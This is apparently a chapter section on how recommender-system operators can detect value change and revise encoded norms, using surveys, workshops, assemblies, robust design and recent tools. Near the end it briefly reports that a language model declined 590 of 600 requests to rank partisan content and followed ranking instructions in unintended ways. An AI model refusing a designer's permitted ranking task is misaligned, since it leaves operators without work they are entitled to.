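Stability also prevents a system from reacting to noise. Suppose an operator surveys 1,000 people every month on whether to demote violent videos, and follows the majority. If opinion is evenly split, chance will reverse the rule five or six times in a year. If the operator changes the rule only when 55 per cent want the change, the probability that chance will reverse it in any given month is less than one in a thousand. But a lasting majority of 52 per cent would then have to wait nearly three years, on average, for a survey to reach that threshold.

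People also need constancy in themselves. Brown suggests that living authentically may require committing to certain projects, since someone who decides every week who she wants to be would hardly seem authentic. A feed that changes with each passing interest makes such commitment harder. If a woman has asked for help learning Portuguese, the recommender should keep showing her lessons even after she spends a week watching football.

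Predictability does not justify keeping a rule that is hurting people. It matters most where several rules would be acceptable and people mainly need to know which one applies. People whom the existing rule treats unjustly benefit least from it, because they can predict only that the injustice will continue. An operator can also keep a norm steady while updating the means of applying it. Most creators can cope with monthly additions to the list of insults that a classifier recognises, but not with monthly changes in whether the feed permits satire.

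## Ways to keep encoded values current

An operator needs a routine for revising encoded values in time without making the feed unpredictable. The routine is a cycle in which people notice a possible change, decide what it requires, alter the system and check the result. Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend repeating the cycle for as long as a technology is in use, because some effects become known only after people have lived with the technology. Delay at any step leaves the encoded values further behind users. In the lag model described earlier, an encoding that updates half as fast falls twice as far behind.

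### Noticing a change

Repeated surveys are the most direct method. The operator asks the same question in the same words at regular intervals, and includes people who don't use the service. Small changes show up only in large samples. With 1,000 people in each survey and opinion near an even split, a difference of less than about 4.4 percentage points could easily be due to chance. If support for a norm moves by about two points a year, as American support for restricting false information did, the operator needs more than two years to detect the change with samples of 1,000, and about one year with samples of 5,000. General studies such as the World Values Survey cover basic values, so they help explain a trend but seldom indicate which ranking rule to change.

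Complaints arrive much sooner. A newsroom may hear within an hour that readers find a headline about a suicide cruel. But the people who complain are not a representative sample, and a campaign can organise thousands of complaints in a day. It is therefore better to count how many different people complain per million views than to count complaints, and to read a random sample of what they wrote. A form that offers only the old categories, such as "spam" and "nudity", will hide new concerns, so it also needs a box for free text. Some people never learn that they have something to complain about, such as a musician who doesn't know that the feed has stopped recommending their songs.

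Complaints may also come late because people don't yet hold the values they would need to recognise a problem. In *Modelling Value Change*, de Wildt and van de Poel (2024) simulate societies in which people can recognise a moral problem only if they hold a relevant value. In their example, a society without environmental values burns coal, and its members may not see the damage as a problem until it becomes undeniable. That recognition depends on values is an assumption of the simulation, not a result. If it also holds for feeds, surveys and complaints will both miss some problems when they are easiest to fix.

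Text analysis can pick up earlier signs that values are changing. ValueMonitor, a tool that Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend, traces values in writing about a technology, even where the writers don't name them. The research behind it uses topic models, which find groups of words that tend to occur in the same texts. For example, an article that mentions "tracking", "consent" and "profile" is probably about privacy. An operator could run such a model every month on news coverage, app reviews and parliamentary debates about recommenders to see which values are getting more attention.

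However, a value can get more attention without becoming more important to people. One scandal can triple the number of articles about privacy while readers care about it no more than before. Journalists and politicians also write far more of these texts than ordinary users do. And because vocabulary changes, the model needs updating, as a hate speech classifier does. When the monthly figures rise, it is better to ask people what they think before changing a weight.

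A scheduled risk assessment makes staff examine values that nobody has brought up. The largest platforms in the EU must carry one out every year, and smaller operators can do so voluntarily. For each encoded value, reviewers ask whether people still understand it the same way, whether new kinds of content have appeared, and who would be worse off if the encoding were wrong. A yearly assessment is too slow for sudden changes, which de Wildt and van de Poel discuss as moral revolutions, so the operator should also list events that trigger an immediate review, such as a new law or the replacement of a language model.

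### Deciding what the change requires

Suppose a survey shows that fewer people than before want a feed to demote violent videos. Respondents might want less demotion of all such videos, or only of those that document war crimes. Someone has to find out which, then decide how to respond.

Expert review suits questions of fact. When Meta asked its Oversight Board whether its COVID-19 rules were still needed, the board took nine months to reply. In April 2023 it advised Meta to keep removing dangerous falsehoods while the global health emergency lasted, but to reassess each of the 80 claims on its list. Doctors and epidemiologists can help with that reassessment, but their expertise doesn't cover how much risk is worth accepting for the sake of open debate, and a panel that the company appoints has no public mandate to decide that.

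Stakeholder workshops bring in people who know how the recommender affects them. Kompan's *Validated self-assessment and checklist for Trustworthy RS* describes a series that researchers at KInIT, a Slovak institute, held for a company in online retail. The researchers first sorted stakeholders by how strongly the recommender might affect them and how much say they had in its design, so as to recruit people with much at stake and little influence. Participants rated 31 values on a five-point scale, and the researchers wrote scenarios in which some of each group's ten highest-rated values conflicted. Business staff, outsiders and developers then discussed the scenarios in separate three-hour workshops.

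As one might expect, business staff stressed the organisation's goals, outsiders stressed users and society, and developers favoured values they could turn into technical features. If only developers had attended, the results would have leaned towards values that are easy to code.

The researchers then used the values hierarchy to derive 23 requirements from these discussions. For example, the system should ask users to confirm a newly detected interest before acting on it, and users should be able to edit what the system has inferred about them. The same stakeholders validated the list, which shows that it reflects what they meant but not that other shoppers would agree.

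People can also agree on a value and disagree about whether a company has honoured it. Chen, Piao and colleagues (2022), in *Practitioners Versus Users*, interviewed 20 users and 10 practitioners from Chinese platforms that recommend restaurants, travel and other local services. They asked about recommendation quality, privacy, transparency, fairness and trustworthiness. Practitioners described measures they had taken on privacy and trustworthiness, but users considered these insufficient. The two groups approached fairness from different starting points. Chen and colleagues attribute the tensions partly to unequal power and partly to different objectives, needs and ways of evaluating the system. Thirty interviews about one kind of platform can't show how common these tensions are, but they give a reason to distrust a review in which the engineers who built a privacy feature also decide whether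 it is adequate.

A deliberative assembly is the most demanding method. Organisers choose members by lot to resemble the population, let them question experts and affected people, and ask them to vote after discussion. The best-known example is Ireland's 99-member Citizens' Assembly. In 2017, 64 per cent of its members recommended allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons, which went further than many politicians had expected. The next year, 66 per cent of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban, so in this case the judgement of a small group that had studied the issue was close to that of the whole electorate.

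Assemblies can also work across borders. In December 2022, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab convened more than 6,000 people from 32 countries online to discuss bullying in virtual reality. But Meta was free to ignore their conclusions, and an operator that picks the question can avoid awkward ones.

Experts and native speakers can add a word to a list of insults in a day, so an operator doesn't need an assembly for that. Workshops are better for finding out what a norm requires in practice, especially for people the designers rarely meet. Assemblies are best saved for trade-offs that affect a whole society, such as how much political argument a dominant feed should show, because those decisions most need to be made by a group that can claim to represent the public.

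### Designing for later revision

How easily a team can carry out a decision depends on choices it made years before. Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend three strategies that van de Poel proposed for handling values that may change.

An adaptable design lets people change the system's composition or configuration. For example, a system might use a classifier to estimate whether a comment is insulting, and a separate file to set the penalty. Depending on how people's values have changed, the team can revise either one without changing the other. The team can't revise these separately in a single model trained to output a finished ranking.

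Flexibility in use means people can use an unchanged product in different ways. Van Der Weij and colleagues give the example of a thermostat that people can also set by hand. Similarly, a news app with both a personalised feed and an edited front page still serves a reader who stops wanting personalisation. In software, this strategy overlaps with adaptable design, since a setting can count as either.

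Value robustness is a design's ability to remain good enough if people later rank, understand or specify the relevant values differently. To achieve this, designers list several sets of values that people might come to hold and choose the option that scores best on average across them, rather than the one that best fits today's values. Van Der Weij and colleagues suggest using techno-ethical scenarios to find plausible sets. Scenario writers describe current morals, anticipate the controversies a technology could start, and imagine how those might end.

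Keeping encoded values current can conflict with making a system reliable. Engineers sometimes remove settings that could go wrong so that the system keeps working when circumstances change, but this may also make it hard to revise.

### A choice between two designs

Suppose a news service is choosing between two designs. Design X ranks articles to closely match each reader's reading history. Design Y combines a shared set of main stories with topics that readers pick. The team scores each design from 0 to 10 under today's values and under two alternative sets of values.

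| What readers value | Design X | Design Y |
|---|---|---|
| Today: personal relevance comes first | 9 | 7 |
| Alternative 1: shared knowledge of public affairs comes first | 4 | 7 |
| Alternative 2: privacy comes to include not being profiled | 3 | 6 |

Let *p* be the probability that today's values persist, and suppose the two alternatives are equally likely. The expected scores are then

X: 9*p* + 3.5(1 − *p*) = 3.5 + 5.5*p*

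Y: 7*p* + 6.5(1 − *p*) = 6.5 + 0.5*p*

Both equal 6.8 when *p* is 0.6, so X is better only if today's values persist with a probability above 0.6. The threshold here doesn't depend on which alternative is more likely, because X is 2 points ahead under today's values and 3 points behind under either alternative.

The threshold falls if the team can revise quickly. Suppose the service plans for three years, any change in values comes at the start, and the team can replace X with Y after one year. If values change, choosing X then loses 3 points in the first year only, an average of 1 point a year. Ignoring the cost of the replacement, X is better whenever *p* exceeds one third. A team should therefore lean more towards Y, the robust choice, if it expects to have trouble replacing its system later.

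A design can also have a high average but fail badly under one set of values. For example, a design that scored 10, 10 and 1 would average 7, compared with 6.7 for Y. For harms that people could not reasonably accept, designers should set a minimum score first and compare averages only among the designs that meet it. The scores are judgements, so the people who produce them should include some who would be worse off under each alternative.

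### Four recent tools

Several research teams have built tools that make part of a recommender quick to revise. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) offers users a library of values with adjustable weights. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) adds a user's written request to the ranking score. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) asks people about their preferences while they scroll. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to reorder videos according to the designer's instruction.

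| Tool | Who can revise | What they can revise | How soon the feed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexandria | Users | Weights on 78 values, applied to about 70 posts that X has already selected | 5 to 10 seconds |
| CTRL-Rec | Users, while the operator sets the weight | One term in the score, which can also affect the choice of candidates | Almost at once |
| Compass | Users | Descriptions of what to see more of or avoid | At once for removed or inserted videos, gradually for the rest |
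| Re-ranking by instruction | Designers | The wording that tells a model how to order 30 videos | At the next ranking, without retraining |

For Alexandria, Kolluri and colleagues began with 145 values from six published lists, including the catalogue by Stray and colleagues. They kept the 111 that a reader could identify in a single post, then merged those that usually occurred together, which left 78. A language model rates each post from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expresses each value a user has chosen. The software multiplies each rating by the weight the user gave that value, between −1 and 1, and adds up the results. If a user gives wisdom a weight of 1 and spam −0.5, a post rated 2 for wisdom and 1 for spam scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If she later cuts the weight for wisdom to 0.2, the post's score falls to −0.1 and it ranks lower.

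Of 12 people who tried both the whole library and one of the six lists, 10 preferred the library. In a larger experiment, 257 American users of X re-ranked their own feeds for ten minutes, 44 of them with the whole library. The available options affected what people seemed to value. Participants who had only the list containing "equality" gave that value an average weight of 0.50, while those with the library gave it 0.07. Kolluri and colleagues think the second group may have found closer matches, such as "tolerance" or "broadminded". An operator that treated choices from a short menu as a survey would therefore overestimate demand for the values on it.

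The method can't represent values that describe a whole feed rather than a single post, so the researchers had to leave out diversity of content.

**CTRL-Rec.** The formula adds one term to the usual weighted sum:

score = usual score + *w* × (how well the item fits the request)

Asking a large language model to judge every item for every request would take far too long, so the researchers had one judge 220,000 examples in advance and trained two faster models to imitate it. One turns a request into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for each film. Multiplying the two lists gives an estimate of how well the film fits the request. The system computes the films' lists beforehand, so a new request needs only one quick computation, and the system can search the whole catalogue instead of reordering a few candidates.

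Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films, spent eight minutes with the tool plus filters for genre and decade, and eight minutes with the filters alone. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control at 5.4 with the tool and 4.4 without it, and their satisfaction at 5.7 and 4.9. They marked about the same share of films as interesting (16 per cent with the tool and 14 per cent without it). The participants were film enthusiasts choosing films, a task in which people know they want something and have time to describe it.

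How much a user's request affects the recommendations depends largely on *w*. The study set it to 0.995, which favoured the request heavily over past ratings. Carroll and colleagues note that platforms usually set such weights by experiment. A company that chose *w* to maximise time in the app could let users type requests but give those requests little weight.

A standing request can go out of date like any other encoded value. Someone who asks for football in June may have lost interest by October and forgotten the request. Compass, an extension for YouTube Shorts, therefore checks with users while they use it. If someone dislikes a video after watching several like it, Compass may suggest a preference for avoiding such videos. It also asks the user when it can't tell whether a video fits an existing preference.

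It then removes unwanted videos and inserts wanted ones. If fewer than 6 per cent of recent videos match something the user wants, it also watches and likes matching videos in a background tab, so that YouTube's recommender will offer more. This works without the platform's cooperation, but it adds views and likes that no person chose to the platform's records. An operator that used those records to study changing tastes would mistake the software's activity for users' choices.

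Barua and colleagues gave Compass to eight people and a version without the prompts to seven others, for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. People in the Compass group refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times in the other group. About 49 per cent of the videos in the Compass group's feeds matched what they had asked to see more of, compared with 20 per cent in the other group. The groups did not differ significantly in how well the feed avoided unwanted content. Fifteen people, mostly recruited through personal contacts, are too few for firm conclusions. Participants also wrote mainly about topics, such as restaurants in New York, which prompts tied to the current video seem to encourage. They seldom wrote about how they used the app, such as whether they watched compulsively.

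**Re-ranking by instruction.** Ghasemian and colleagues used 9,848 short viewing histories from 97 Americans and the 30 videos that YouTube suggested after each. They had three language models rank the videos under two instructions. Under the first, the models were told only to match the ranking to the person's history. Under the second, they were also told to include a wider range of topics and political views and to rank conspiratorial or extreme videos lower. The table shows how likely a conspiratorial or extreme video was to rank above another randomly chosen video, for people with right-leaning histories. Chance would produce a value of 0.50.

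| Ranking | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube's own order | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Instruction to match the history | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Instruction with the added limits | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

Adding a few sentences to the instruction changed the ranking a great deal. The result matched people's interests less closely than the first instruction's ranking did, but still no worse than YouTube's own order. No viewers saw the new rankings, so the study can't show how they would have responded.

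### Checking the result

A team should test a revision on a small share of users before applying it to everyone. Van Der Weij and colleagues write that introducing a technology on a large scale can be risky and hard to reverse. The team should measure the outcome the norm calls for and anything the change might damage.

Measuring several outcomes separately can expose a partial failure. The second instruction in the YouTube study asked for political variety as well as fewer extreme videos. It moved extreme videos down the ranking, but the views near the top were not clearly more varied than in YouTube's own order. A designer who measured only extreme videos would have thought the whole instruction worked.

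The labels need checking too. Ghasemian and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to decide which videos were conspiratorial or extreme. Measured against human labels, it identified 88 per cent of such videos, but 38 per cent of the videos it flagged were false positives. The human annotators themselves agreed only moderately. An operator should have people label a fresh sample after each revision, in every language the feed serves, and should not use the same model to rank items and to evaluate the ranking.

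Outsiders can check only part of this. Kompan applied the 23 requirements to Booking.com and to Martinus, a Slovak bookshop. Booking.com met six and failed eight, and Martinus met five and failed eleven. Kompan left the rest unanswered and notes that some items require inside knowledge. For both companies, the unanswered items included whether the system profiles people by sensitive information, whether it keeps out advertising that conflicts with users' interests, and whether anyone checks for discrimination. A company that wants people to trust its revisions has to publish evidence on such points or give auditors access.

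Finally, the team should ask people about the new version some months later, including people who never saw it. If the team asks only users, their approval could be a result of the change itself, as in the example of political mockery.

### Objections to user controls and frequent revision

Few people use controls. Barua and colleagues cite research showing that users seldom discover settings pages and often forget the ones they have used. In their own study, one participant who got no prompts forgot that the system existed. Prompts in the feed help, but too many annoy people, who can learn to dismiss them unread. Most users will therefore keep the default, and an operator can't assume they agree with it. Controls are a useful addition for people who want something unusual, but the default still needs the whole cycle of surveys, workshops and checks.

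Personal settings cannot determine what people owe each other, even if everyone uses them. In the Alexandria experiment, 41 per cent of participants with access to the whole library of values lowered the ranking of posts that expressed "adherence to norms". They were entitled to do so because it affected only what they read. But norms that protect other people, such as the one against humiliating a stranger, belong in the common rules. The operator should revise those rules through a process that gives the people they protect a say.

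A language model may also misread an instruction, or follow it in a way nobody intended. Ghasemian and colleagues built artificial viewing histories in which topic and political side pointed to different videos. Models asked to match a history mostly followed the topic for abortion and immigration, but for elections they leaned towards the viewer's political side, although the instruction did not mention politics. When another instruction asked for partisan content, GPT-5.6 Sol declined 590 of 600 requests. Replacing one model with another could therefore change a feed even if the instruction stayed the same. To guard against this, engineers can keep a few hundred test cases with agreed answers and run them whenever the wording or the model changes.

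The political objection is harder to answer. If staff can change a ranking rule in an afternoon, a minister can ask them to do so. When rules change every week, a political favour is also harder to notice because it can pass as routine maintenance. An operator can reduce the risk by setting different update rules for different parts of the system. Staff might update word lists at any time, but change a norm only after publishing the evidence and waiting a month, except in emergencies defined beforehand. The operator can also publish every request from a government or party.

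These safeguards do not protect a company whose managers want to please a government, and a waiting period also delays good changes. But a company that refuses to revise its rules will still face pressure from whoever benefits from the old ones. A public record at least lets outsiders compare the stated reason for a change with its timing. Users had no such record when Meta cited their wishes as the reason both for reducing political content and for restoring it.

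### A revision record

The table shows a possible record for an invented news recommender that serves two countries. Each entry names one person who must act, because a norm assigned to a whole department tends to go unreviewed. Each entry also has a trigger and a date, so that a review happens even if nothing seems to have gone wrong.

| | Both countries | Country A only | Country B only |
|---|---|---|---|
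| Value | Being informed | Fair elections | Respect for the dead |
| Norm | A headline should not mislead readers about the article | The feed should not recommend new campaign items on the day before a vote | The feed should not show identifiable dead people without a warning |
| Metric | Share of top-ten headlines that raters in each country judge misleading (at most 2%) | Number of such items recommended that day (none) | Share of such photographs that appear without a warning in a weekly sample (at most 1%) |
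| Owner | Standards editor | Politics editor for A | Picture editor for B |
| Trigger for an early review | Either country exceeds the limit for two weeks, or engineers replace the headline classifier | Parliament changes the election law | Fifty different readers object to the rule in one week |
| Next review | 1 March 2027 | 1 June 2027 | 1 September 2027 |

Suppose a war begins near country B in January 2027, and 80 readers complain in a week that the warnings hide evidence of attacks on civilians. The picture editor invites bereaved families, reporters and some of the readers to a workshop instead of waiting until September. Most of them want to keep the warnings but think a plain grey screen conceals too much. Engineers then test a warning that gives the time and place of the photograph. If readers in the test find the reports easier to follow and the families don't object, the editor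 enters the new norm in the record with the old wording, the reasons, the names of any officials who asked for a change, and a review date in April. Nothing changes for readers in country A, whose editors have received no such complaints.
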